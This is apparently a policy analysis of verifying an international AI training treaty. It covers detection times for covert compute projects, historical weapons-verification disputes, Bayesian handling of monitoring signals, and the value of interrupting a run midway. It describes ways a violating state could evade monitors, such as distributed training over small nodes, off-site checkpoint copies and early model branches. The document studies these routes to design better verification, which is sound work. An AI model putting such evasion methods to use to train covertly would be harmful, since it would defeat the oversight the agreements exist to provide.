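| MIRI, high end, and the Plan A branch | 500,000 | 29 days |
| Koopmanschap and Barten, upper limit | about 1 million | 14 days |
| Plan A, median before later detection | 1.5 million | 10 days |

The AI Futures Project estimates that hidden chips would take more than a decade to bring a decisive advantage, mainly because there would be so few of them. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would be doing AI research openly, so the hidden project would have about one two-hundredth as much computing power for research as the open projects. Plan A also relies on more chips rather than better algorithms to make AI more capable, because a hidden project can copy algorithms but not chips.

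By this argument, intelligence agencies would have years to find a secret research programme. They would have far less time if the agreement is supposed to prevent individual training runs, since the same 500,000 chips could finish a large run in a month.

By 2040, eleven years after the deal, the governments in the scenario are very confident that no covert project exists. Their confidence comes mainly from future lie detectors and ways to verify AI work without revealing secrets. The authors think somebody would very probably discover a project of this size even without such tools, but they are less sure. In *Plan A*, a follow-up post on open research questions, Larsen (2026) says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

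### How long did hidden weapons programmes stay hidden?

The table shows three nuclear sites and one biological weapons programme. The dates are approximate, because governments have published only part of what they knew and when they knew it.

| Site or programme | Work began | Foreign intelligence understood it | Public disclosure | Delay until intelligence understood it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
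| Natanz, Iran | 2000–2001 | By mid-2002 | August 2002 | Up to 2 years |
| Fordow, Iran | 2006–2007 | By early 2009 | September 2009 | Up to 3 years |
| Al-Kibar, Syria | About 2001 | Spring 2007 | April 2008 | About 6 years |
| Soviet biological weapons | 1973 | 1989 | 1992 | About 16 years |

An Iranian opposition group revealed the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran built a second enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. When the American, British and French leaders revealed it, US officials said they had watched the site for several years. Syria was building a reactor at Al-Kibar with North Korean help. According to US officials, satellites had shown an unusual building there, but analysts did not understand its purpose until they obtained photographs taken inside.

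Intelligence agencies took years to find the three nuclear sites, but the sites also took years to build, and the agencies found each one before it had produced any nuclear material. Iran first fed uranium into a centrifuge at Natanz in 2003 and began enriching at Fordow in late 2011. Israel destroyed the Syrian reactor before it ran.

A hidden AI project might leave much less time. The delays in the table start with the first work on the site, so the fair comparison includes the construction of the data centre:

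- At a new site built as fast as Horinger, a 90-day run would end about 700 days after work began. Discovery within two years, as at Natanz, might come before training or shortly after it had finished.
- At a factory converted as fast as Colossus 1, the same run would end after about 200 days. Intelligence agencies would have to be several times faster than the longest possible delay at Natanz.
- If the chips were already installed and working, they would have only the 90 days of the run.

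The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long a state can hide a very large project. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed medicines. Western governments were suspicious, especially after a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk that Moscow blamed on bad meat. They learned the programme's scale only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

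These cases are not a fair sample, because a programme that nobody has found cannot appear in the table. Suppose many states run hidden projects, each with a 5% chance of exposure per year. The average project would stay hidden for almost 20 years. But after ten years, only 40% would have been exposed, and those would have been hidden for an average of 4.6 years. A historian who knew only about the exposed projects would think that intelligence found projects four times as fast as it did.

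Intelligence may also be faster than the table suggests. Agencies may keep a discovery secret to protect an informant. Projects that they uncover at the planning stage attract less attention than ones that stay hidden for years, and some governments may never start a project because they expect it to be discovered. Four cases are too few to show how far these biases cancel out, so the table is better evidence that long delays happen than of how common they are.

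### A 20% chance each year

Suppose intelligence has a 20% chance of exposing a hidden project in any year, and this chance stays constant. The probability of exposure within t years is then

1 − 0.8ᵗ

| Period | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|
| 30-day run | 2% |
| 90-day run | 5% |
| 120-day run | 7% |
| Three years of preparation and training | 49% |
| Eleven years, as from 2029 to 2040 in Plan A | 91% |

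The 20% figure is illustrative, but it shows why people can be confident that a secret programme will eventually come to light and still doubt that anyone would catch a particular run. To have a 95% chance of catching a 90-day run in progress, intelligence would need to expose such runs after 30 days on average. At 20% a year, the average is four and a half years.

Most of the chance of exposure therefore comes during preparation. If a three-year project ends with a 90-day training run, the chance of exposure before training starts is 46%, and the run adds only 3 percentage points. The example probably understates the importance of preparation, because that is when the violator has to buy chips, hire people and find a building.

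A violator who prepares before the agreement begins avoids some of this risk. At that stage, a large order of chips may be legal and look like any other. The first year of diversion in the AI Futures Project's estimate falls in this period. Intelligence agencies would need to start counting chips and tracking purchases during the negotiations or earlier.

### Thousands of small sites

A violator who wants to avoid using one conspicuous building can divide the run among many small groups of chips, called nodes. Each node trains a copy of the model on a different part of the data, and the nodes exchange their proposed changes to the weights over the internet.

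MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a gap in the draft treaty that made distributed training attractive. Such training was already illegal, because the limit of 16 H100s per unregistered cluster covered chips that work together over a network. But it was hard to prove, because if inspectors found one node below the limit, its owner could deny that it belonged to anything larger.

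The MIRI researcher built a simulator to predict how well such networks would train at untried sizes. Based on the results, MIRI added a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of fast chip memory per unregistered cluster, the amount in 16 H100s. The new limit matters because some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. Nvidia's older A100 has about a third of the H100's speed but the same 80 gigabytes of memory. The new limit reduces the number of A100s allowed in an unregistered node from 50 to 16.

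According to MIRI, the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and forces the violator to use five times as many nodes. The total would be in the tens of thousands. MIRI argues that exposure then becomes much more likely for several reasons:

- The violator needs more secret purchases and more ways to disguise the payments.
- Technicians have to visit every node to install and repair it, and any of them could report the network.
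- A challenge inspection at one node might reveal its connections to others, even if the violator disguises the traffic.
- The parties to the treaty would already have located most chips, so few would be left for a secret network.

MIRI concludes that a violator is highly unlikely to keep such an operation secret. By April 2026, MIRI had published only a summary of this work, and the simulator extrapolates from smaller experiments, so the number of nodes is uncertain. The argument about the people involved also depends on how likely each person is to reveal the operation.

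If n people know enough to expose the project, and each has an independent chance q of doing so in a year, the probability of exposure within t years is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿᵗ

The next table uses q = 0.1%, or one person in a thousand each year. This is again only an illustration.

| People who know enough | During a 90-day run | Over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 14% |
| 500 | 12% | 78% |
| 5,000 | 71% | nearly 100% |

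If one technician looked after 50 nodes, a network of 20,000 nodes would need 400 technicians. The chance that one of them exposed it would be about 9% during a 90-day run and 70% over three years. MIRI's argument is therefore much stronger for the whole project than for the run alone. But a violator might tell the technicians that the machines serve an ordinary company, so most of them would have nothing to report.

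### What if the project needs few people?

Instead of using thousands of sites, a state could put 10,000 chips in one building on a military base and admit only a small, vetted team that it can keep under watch. In the example with q = 0.1%, a team of 50 would have a 1% chance of exposure during a 90-day run and a 14% chance over three years. Guards, electricians and delivery drivers would notice the building, but they wouldn't need to know what it was for.

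The Soviet case suggests that 0.1% may be far too high for a closed state. Biopreparat and the military laboratories that worked with it employed tens of thousands of people at their peak. If they employed an average of 20,000 people over the 16 years before Pasechnik defected, the programme had 320,000 person-years of work before one insider revealed its scale. At that rate, even a project with 5,000 people would have about a 5% chance of exposure over three years.

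This is a rough calculation from a single case, chosen because the secret lasted so long. Many of the employees knew only their own part of the work, and Soviet citizens could hardly travel. AI researchers today have more contacts abroad, and a state that recruited them would have to explain why they had disappeared from public work. But the case shows that a large workforce does not guarantee an early leak.

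MIRI thinks the researchers critical to frontier AI probably number in the hundreds, few enough for monitors to follow much more closely than they could follow everyone who works with AI. One of its researchers guesses that without the top 500, algorithms would improve at about a third of the current rate. MIRI has in mind an agreement that gives monitors access, for example by placing auditors in AI companies. A foreign agency acting alone would have much more trouble finding out what 500 people did each day, especially if they lived in the violator's country.

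The number of people critical to new research is also a poor guide to how many people one forbidden run needs. A team that copies a published recipe, or continues training a released checkpoint, needs competent engineers but perhaps none of the top 500. Tracking leading researchers is therefore more likely to expose a secret programme that tries to advance the field than a run that repeats known methods on a larger scale.

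Better algorithms could also reduce the number of chips needed. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that researchers might find a method efficient enough to make AI superhumanly capable on modest hardware. A hidden project could then be too small for chip accounting to detect. Another participant largely disagreed, arguing that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on scale. But MIRI cites early research suggesting that experiments often need little computing power, since researchers developed about two-thirds of the recent innovations it examined with less than the equivalent of 16 H100s.

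AI systems that do research could also allow a violator to tell fewer researchers about the project, leaving foreign agencies with fewer people to recruit or follow. MIRI warns that verification would become more difficult once AI drives much of the research, which is one of its main reasons for wanting an agreement soon. Transformer reported that OpenAI planned to run an automated AI research "intern" later in 2026, using about eight times as much effective computing power as DeepSeek has in total. A violator running such a system on that scale, however, would have to hide far more chips.

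## How long does it take to turn a suspicious signal into a finding of violation?

A hot roof, a silent chip or an informant's story gives monitors a reason to suspect a covert run. States need more than suspicion before they declare that another state has broken an agreement, and they usually go through six steps:

| Step | Mainly technical or political | Time in a fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the anomaly | Technical | 1 day |
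| Rule out innocent causes | Technical | 3 days |
| Ask for an explanation | Political | 2 days |
| Gain access | Political | 2 days |
| Agree on the facts | Both | 7 days |
| Declare a violation | Political | 3 days |

The times are rough judgments for a declared site with working sensors, in a state that answers questions and admits inspectors. They add up to 18 days. If the state does neither, the last four steps can take years.

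Better equipment speeds up only the technical work. Baker and colleagues point out that if requests for clarification and political deliberations take days, making the checks a few hours faster may not be a priority.

They also describe how monitors could escalate. A simple question might settle the matter, and a permanent commission of experts from both sides could deal with such questions promptly. If doubts remain, monitors could check more chips and interview more employees at the suspicious site. They could then ask for access that the agreement normally rules out, such as permission for people to read the operator's code. In an emergency, they could demand that the operator switch off its chips during the investigation.

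### Why one signal is rarely enough

Suppose 1% of monitored sites are hiding forbidden training, and a test flags 90% of these but also 5% of the innocent ones. Out of 10,000 sites, the test flags 90 of the 100 violators and 495 of the 9,900 innocent sites. A flagged site therefore has only a 90 in 585 chance of being a violator, or about 15%.

Bayes' rule gives the general formula:

P(violation given a signal) = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

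Here p is the prior (the probability of a violation before the test), d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. If a second, independent test with the same error rates also flags the site, the 15% becomes the new prior and the probability of a violation rises to 77%. A third positive test raises it to 98%. If the second test finds nothing, the probability falls from 15% to 2%.

The answer also depends on how likely each government thought a violation was before the tests, and governments may disagree about that. After two positive tests, a rival that started at 10% would be 97% sure of a violation, while an ally of the suspect that started at 0.1% would be only 24% sure. Both would have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, so better sensors alone may not bring them to agree.

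The calculation changes if the tests can fail for the same reason, such as a software update that affects both the power meter and the chips' own readings. If half of the innocent sites that fail the first test also fail the second for this reason, and the detection rate stays at 90%, the probability of a violation after two positive results is 25% instead of 77%. A third positive result from a test with the same weakness raises it to 37%. Clean results can also mislead, because a disguise that defeats one sensor may defeat a similar one.

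Monitors should therefore choose further checks that are unlikely to be set off by the same innocent cause as the first alarm. The next table assumes that a power meter raised the first alarm. The 3 days for network records come from the earlier example of 100 samples a day, and the 24 days come from the example of cloudy Landsat images. The other times are judgments.

| Further check | Time needed | Could the same innocent cause explain both signals? |
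|---|---|---|
| Another day of power readings | 1 day | Very often |
| Network records compared with the operator's list of jobs | 3 days | Sometimes, for example after an undeclared software change |
| A visit to read protected logs | 9 days, including 2 to gain access | Rarely |
| Private interviews with staff | 1–2 weeks | Rarely |
| A free thermal satellite image | 24 days on average | Very often, because permitted work also produces heat |

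In the fast case, the power alarm comes on day 1, the network records arrive on day 4 and the results of the visit arrive on day 15. If all three point to a violation and are independent, monitors reach 98% confidence on day 15, three days before the formal declaration. They could save three days by requesting the visit without waiting for the network records, but they would then have to visit 585 of the example's 10,000 sites instead of about 106.

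### Four cases that took years

The table shows three nuclear and missile disputes that ended in a formal finding and one that ended in an admission.

| Case | Start of the dispute | Finding or admission | Time | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's nuclear programme | August 2002 | 24 September 2005, IAEA finding | 3 years 1 month | Reluctance to accuse |
| Syria's reactor | September 2007 | 9 June 2011, IAEA finding | 3 years 9 months | Refused access and missing evidence |
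| Krasnoyarsk radar | 1983 | 23 October 1989, Soviet admission | about 6 years | Soviet refusal to admit the violation |
| Russia's 9M729 missile | 2013 | 4 December 2018, NATO finding | more than 5 years | Probably protection of sources |

Even the shortest of these delays is more than nine times as long as a 120-day run.

**Iran.** The IAEA began to investigate Iran after the 2002 disclosure of the enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005) lists six resolutions and a statement that its board adopted between June 2003 and November 2004, none of which made a formal finding of non-compliance. The board made that finding in September 2005, citing breaches that the agency had already described in a 2003 report.

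A lack of evidence therefore cannot explain at least the last 20 months of the delay. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran during this period, as Langenbach describes in a brief for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and an accusation could have ended the talks. Even the finding gave Iran another chance, because the board set no date for referring the matter to the UN Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures*. The board referred it in February 2006, and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan (2006) passed on the documents.

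A newer finding against Iran shows a similar gap. The IAEA's board declared Iran non-compliant on 12 June 2025, after the agency had spent years investigating uranium traces at undeclared sites. The board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council only in September 2026, almost 15 months later, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

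Israel bombed Syria's reactor at Al-Kibar, which the IAEA calls Dair Alzour, in September 2007. Within seven weeks Syria had removed much of the equipment, then demolished and buried the rest. The agency's director general didn't tell the board about the alleged reactor until June 2008, although foreign intelligence services had understood the building's purpose since spring 2007. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), the director general regretted that nobody had given the agency the information in time. The governments involved may have wanted to protect whoever supplied photographs from inside the building, and Israel also wanted to keep its attack secret.

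Inspectors visited the site once, in June 2008, and found particles of processed uranium. Syria said they came from Israel's missiles, an explanation the IAEA considered improbable. Syria then refused further access, saying the site was military. The director general evaluated American intelligence and looked for public data that supported it before he agreed with the American conclusion (Carnegie Endowment, 2011). On 24 May 2011 he called the building "very likely" a reactor, and added that absolute proof of compliance or non-compliance is impossible. The board adopted its finding 16 days later (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2011).

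Confirmation came only after a new Syrian government let inspectors back into the site in August 2026 (Fayez and Dincel, 2026, *Syria grants IAEA access to Deir ez-Zor site for 1st time*). The IAEA then established that the old government had failed to report a reactor under construction, a fuel plant and a fuel store, according to ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). It also found about 73 tonnes of uranium metal, mostly in fuel rods. The board closed the case on 9 September 2026, 19 years after the bombing (The Straits Times, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*).

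**Krasnoyarsk.** In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction in Siberia. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country to build missile-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outwards. Satellites could show that the Krasnoyarsk radar stood far inland and faced the interior. According to Gertz (1985), *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*, American officials were calling it the most serious violation of the treaty by August 1985.

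The Soviet Union claimed that the radar tracked objects in space. In an internal note of 24 December 1986, published by George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty. Moscow took another 34 months to say so publicly. During a treaty review in 1988, a Soviet official told the Americans that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed destroying the radar, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* thought the radar had become a matter of "face".

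The United States increased the pressure in 1988 by refusing new nuclear arms agreements until the radar was gone (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*). Arms Control Wonk (2019) notes that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted and needed such an agreement. On 23 October 1989 his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, called the radar "a clear violation" (Los Angeles Times, *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, 1990).

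The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. American officials raised concerns with Moscow about a Russian cruise missile in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of a violation in July 2014. They did not publicly give the missile's Russian name, 9M729, until late 2017, and Russian officials meanwhile claimed not to know which missile they meant. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, so routine visits could not help settle the dispute.

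In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained how Russia had disguised the tests. It fired the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher and over short distances from a mobile one. Each kind of test could look legal on its own, but together they showed a violation. Publishing the test data earlier might have shown Russia how the Americans had collected them. NATO's foreign ministers jointly declared a violation on 4 December 2018. Russia has never admitted a violation and says the missile's range is below 500 kilometres.

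These cases are famous because they were difficult, so a typical query would probably take less time. But even a small question can take years if the state cooperates slowly. In 2008 the IAEA found unexplained uranium particles at a small research reactor in Syria. Syria gave an explanation in June 2009, but the agency's samples did not support it. That November, Syria gave another explanation and admitted unreported experiments. Inspectors visited a related plant in April 2011. The following month, the IAEA accepted that Syria's account was consistent with its results and returned the matter to routine inspections.

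### Three inspections or seven

Evidence can also remain ambiguous because governments cannot agree on how much checking to allow. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

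Daley argues in *Proving the Negative* (War on the Rocks, 19 August 2026) that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. Inspections also gave the other side a chance to spy. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

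Science could not settle the number of inspections, as an invented example shows. Suppose instruments record 100 ambiguous tremors a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors choose which ones to visit at random. Three visits have a 14% chance of finding at least one test, and seven have a 31% chance. A geologist can improve these odds by picking out the most suspicious tremors, but cannot say whether a 31% chance of exposure would deter a superpower.

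Politicians can use this kind of uncertainty to block an agreement. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification for the example of "cavity decoupling", in which a state weakens the tremor from a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. The method could work, but its usefulness depended on the geology, how the state built the cavity, and what other traces it left. Opponents of a test ban stressed the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters stressed how hard the method would be to carry out.

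Daley expects the same argument over limits on AI training. Someone will have to decide the smallest undeclared run that monitors must be able to detect, how quickly they must detect it, and with what probability. Opponents could present every imaginable evasion as proof that nobody can verify the agreement.

### When better monitoring exposes more secrets

Daley mainly argues that better monitoring can make agreement harder. He considers a deal in which the United States and China declare in advance every training run above a certain size. The data that show whether a state is complying also reveal other things. A series of simple compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of broken chips might show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could store these data and learn more from them later with better AI.

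He describes a loop in which a state that fears spying restricts the data it provides, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more certainty, which requires more intrusive monitoring and makes the fear of spying worse.

Baker and colleagues want routine tests to output only "yes" or "no", so that they reveal as little as possible. When a result is ambiguous, monitors may need more detail to get from an anomaly to a finding, but even a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm. A system that protects secrets well in routine use may therefore have to disclose some of them when the two governments trust each other least.

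Daley's argument is conceptual, and he does not measure how much any particular monitoring system would leak. He thinks governments could slow the loop by designing systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what monitors collect. He admits that whether this would work against a determined state is conjecture. He also recommends joint technical tests before governments commit to positions. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear tests, but its work took two decades, which he considers far too slow for AI.

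### Reaching a finding sooner

An AI agreement could shorten the process in several ways, but each could lead to more false accusations. The table uses the same 10,000 sites as before, of which 100 are violators. The last two rows assume that 80% of flagged violators keep inspectors out under either deadline. They also assume that 10% of flagged innocent sites miss a five-day deadline for arranging access and 40% miss a one-day deadline, perhaps because they have military secrets to put away.

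| Rule for declaring a violation | Violators accused | Innocent sites accused |
|---|---|---|
| One signal | 90 | 495 |
| Two independent signals | 81 | 25 |
| Three independent signals | 73 | 1 |
| One signal and no access within five days | 72 | 50 |
| One signal and no access within one day | 72 | 198 |

If the parties agree beforehand on how much evidence is enough, they don't have to argue about the standard during a crisis. With a low threshold, they would reach findings quickly but accuse many innocent operators. They could instead agree on a different response to each level of evidence, with one signal leading to questions, two to a visit and three to a finding. In the example, 495 innocent sites would have to answer questions and about 25 would receive inspectors, but only one would be falsely accused.

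A violator who knows the threshold can try to stay just below it, for example by spreading a run over several sites that each cause a single anomaly. Baker and colleagues suggest that partial penalties for ambiguous cases could deter this strategy.

If both sides receive the same signed raw readings from a meter, the accuser can present evidence without exposing an informant or a satellite. Other governments can check the analysis themselves, which would have helped in the dispute over the 9M729. But more analysts produce more false alarms. If five governments each run their own test with a 5% false-alarm rate, and their errors are independent, about 2,240 of the 9,900 innocent sites will trigger at least one alarm. Requiring three of the five to agree would cut this to about 11. In practice, the gain would be smaller because governments using the same data would make some of the same errors.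 Raw data would also reveal more secrets than a simple verdict, which is Daley's concern.

The IAEA waited three years for a second visit to the Syrian site before its board acted. With a fixed deadline for granting access, monitors would know within days that a state was keeping them out. Short deadlines also limit the time a state has to remove evidence, as notice periods in arms control treaties do. In the example, shortening the deadline from five days to one raises false accusations from 50 to 198 without catching any more violators. The shorter deadline is justified only if the evidence would otherwise disappear.

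A deadline achieves little unless missing it has consequences. Baker and colleagues note that monitors could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. How strongly a refusal suggests a violation depends on how often innocent states refuse. One signal and a refusal give a 59% probability of a violation with the five-day deadline, but only 27% with the one-day deadline.

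Iraq shows how inferring a violation from obstruction can fail. Its government obstructed UN inspectors in the 1990s, and several governments took this as a sign that it still had banned weapons. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles.

An agreement can reduce this risk by making the refusal itself a violation, an option that Baker and colleagues also mention. A refusal is easy to prove, so monitors could declare that violation within days and take longer to decide whether the state had trained a forbidden model. A state that kept inspectors out but had trained no such model would still be accused, but of a violation it had committed.

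## What is gained by catching a run midway rather than after it ends?

If monitors take years to reach a finding, as they did with Iran and Syria, the violator will have finished its model long before they accuse it. What they could prevent by acting earlier depends on what the violator already has when they act.

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text is about the size of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Pre-training it takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the rule of six operations per parameter per token, or 104 days on 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation.

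| Time of detection | What the violator has | What monitors can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Chips, a building, code and text | The whole model |
| Midway through pre-training (day 52) | Checkpoints | The rest of pre-training and all later phases |
| End of pre-training (day 104) | A model that continues text but is poor at following instructions | The short final phases |
| After the final phases | Finished weights | Large-scale use and the next run |

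Seizing a trained model may leave the violator with an equally good copy, whereas seizing plutonium reduces the violator's stock by an amount inspectors can weigh. At two bytes per parameter, the finished weights take up 800 gigabytes, which can be copied in 11 minutes over a link of 10 gigabits per second and in less than two hours over a link a tenth as fast. Even if inspectors watched the operator erase every disk at the site, they would not know whether another copy existed elsewhere.

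Taking away the chips would limit how widely the violator could use the model but would not prevent all use, because the 800-gigabyte file fits in the memory of 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored. Other people might also steal the file. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) urges states to keep the weights of the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and every finished covert run adds another set of weights to protect.

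A violator can copy a checkpoint too, although the file is larger. For each weight, training software commonly keeps a 32-bit copy and two running averages that guide the next adjustment. If the averages are also 32-bit numbers, a checkpoint for the example is 4.8 terabytes and takes about an hour to copy over the faster link. If monitors shut down the site on day 52, a violator who had saved the checkpoint elsewhere and had another 10,000 chips could finish pre-training in 52 more days, rather than the 104 needed to start again.

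### How much does the second half of training add?

One way to estimate the value of a half-finished run is a formula from 2022. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann and colleagues, used more than 400 training runs to predict a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. The formula is known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model in the same paper:

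L(N, D) = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is not perfectly predictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from limited model size and limited training data.

The original numbers contained an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure and found that the published formula fitted them poorly. Hoffmann's team had rounded the values too much, and their fitting software had stopped too early. The table gives the original values before rounding and the corrected ones.

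| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Corrected | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

With the corrected values, the 400-billion-parameter model has these losses:

- after 7.5 trillion tokens: 1.8172 + 0.0444 + 0.0407 = 1.902
- after 15 trillion tokens: 1.8172 + 0.0444 + 0.0316 = 1.893

The difference is 0.5%. The original values give 1.829 and 1.813, a difference of 0.9%. The next table applies both versions to earlier interruptions.

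| Share of pre-training done | Day | Loss above the finished model's, original | Loss above the finished model's, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.8% | 7.3% |
| 10% | 10 | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| 25% | 26 | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 52 | 0.9% | 0.5% |

Catching the run on day 52 rather than day 104 has more than the slight benefit this evidence alone suggests, because the formula makes the half-finished model look better than it is.

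Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to the final losses of complete runs, in which engineers gradually lower the learning rate so that the weights settle by the end. If monitors interrupt a run halfway, its learning rate is still high, so its loss is higher than the formula predicts for 7.5 trillion tokens. The violator would have to train further to reach even the 1.902. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes a final phase in which the learning rate falls to zero, which takes 5–10% of the training computation.

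The formula is also far outside its range here, since it was fitted to models with at most about 16 billion parameters and runs of at most 500 billion tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main results hold under three ways of counting the parameters. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions get worse the further they are extrapolated to larger runs.

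A difference of 1% also looks small because most of the loss is unavoidable. If we subtract the unavoidable part, E, the second half of training removes 11 or 12% of the loss that better training could still remove. Loss also doesn't translate directly into ability. It is an average over all tokens, many of them easy to predict, while one wrong step can ruin a long piece of work. A small improvement can therefore matter. To use invented rates, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 100-step task 13% of the time, while one that gets each step right 98.5% of the time completes it 22% of the time. Commercial developers pay for the second half of training, which suggests that they find it worth the money.

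### Which abilities come late?

Tests of unfinished models are better evidence than the formula. *ZGCM-1* (2026), by a team at the Zhongguancun Academy in China, reports tests of 54 checkpoints of a model with 7 billion parameters. About 60% of the way through the 4.2 trillion tokens of general pre-training, the model had made 92% of its eventual gain on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but only 76% on HumanEval, a programming test. Stopping the run at that point would therefore deny the violator a larger share of the gain in programming than in general knowledge.

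Much larger jumps can follow during mid-training, a short phase when developers switch to a concentrated mix of mathematics, code and worked examples. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) compares open models' scores, averaged over several tests, before and after such phases.

| Model | Tokens before and after | Mathematics before and after | Code before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
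| Olmo 3 7B | 5.9 and 6.0 trillion | 23.5 and 59.8 | 19.8 and 31.9 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 5.5 and 5.7 trillion | 48.4 and 69.7 | 29.8 and 39.7 |
| Marin 32B | 5.4 and 6.5 trillion | 25.8 and 49.3 | 13.9 and 30.8 |
| Apertus 70B | 12 and 15 trillion | 34.2 and 40.6 | 17.8 and 23.0 |

The gains vary widely. Apertus used the most additional text and gained the least in mathematics, so the choice of text probably matters as much as the amount. The largest Olmo 3 model spent about 45 days in pre-training and a day and a half in mid-training, which raised its mathematics score by almost half. A later phase for longer texts lowered the score to 61.4. Monitors who stopped the run just before mid-training would have caught it very late in the run, but still before much of its ability in mathematics had developed.

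Post-training then took another nine days. The base model scored 43.8 on MATH, a set of competition math problems. Olmo 3.1 Think, which had an extra 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 chips, scored 96.2. The test conditions differed, so post-training may not explain the whole increase, but a base model is clearly not the finished product.

Developers can start reinforcement learning on unfinished models. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with one billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints along the way. After only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised the share of correct answers on school mathematics problems from about 2% to 18%. Some early attempts failed, though, and the method worked less well on harder problems. Checkpoints that did better before reinforcement learning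 also tended to do better after it. An interrupted run therefore still has some value, but further pre-training would help.

Results from larger models are similar. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) reports that a model with 72 billion parameters became better at repairing software with more mid-training, then improved steadily again during reinforcement learning. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a model with extra mid-training led by about two points on a similar test and kept its lead through 20 steps of reinforcement learning. That experiment was short and was run only once, but it gives no sign that reinforcement learning quickly makes up for missing mid-training.

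### Preparing for an interruption

Because of these late gains, detecting a run before its final phases is valuable only if the violator cannot complete those phases elsewhere. For the 400-billion-parameter example, a mid-training phase of 200 billion tokens takes 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. A thousand H100s could do that in two weeks, whereas the whole pre-training would take them almost three years. So if a checkpoint has left the site, monitors have to look for a much smaller cluster than the one they just found.

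A violator who fears discovery could also finish early versions of the model. At 25%, 50% and 75% of pre-training, engineers could copy the current checkpoint, put the copy through mid-training and then continue the main run. Three branches of 200 billion tokens each would add 4% to the computation, or about four days. After the first branch, the violator would always have a usable model, though a weaker one than the run was meant to produce.

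Catching a run midway is most valuable when monitors can keep the checkpoints inside the site, for example with the network gateways that Cankaya's team proposes. Without such control, it still prevents the rest of the training, but the violator keeps the work done so far.

### What late detection is still good for

Even after training ends, the model's owner needs time to test it, adapt it to military or commercial work and find enough chips to run many copies. If other governments learn of the model in the meantime, they can prepare, for instance by repairing software that it might attack. How much time they would have is a guess, because it depends on what the model can do.

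Late detection can also help monitors catch the next run midway. Suppose monitors need 120 days to detect activity at a site, and the violator trains models there one after another, each for 90 days. The monitors would miss the first run but catch the second 30 days in. They would also have learned how the violator hid the first one.

Finally, other states can still punish the violator after the run ends, and the prospect of punishment may deter cheating. But some threats depend on earlier detection. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how rivals could deter a dangerous AI project by threatening to sabotage it before it succeeds, with anything from cyberattacks that degrade the training to strikes on data centres. This threat deters only if rivals can make the project fail, which they cannot do if they notice it after its owner has copied the weights.

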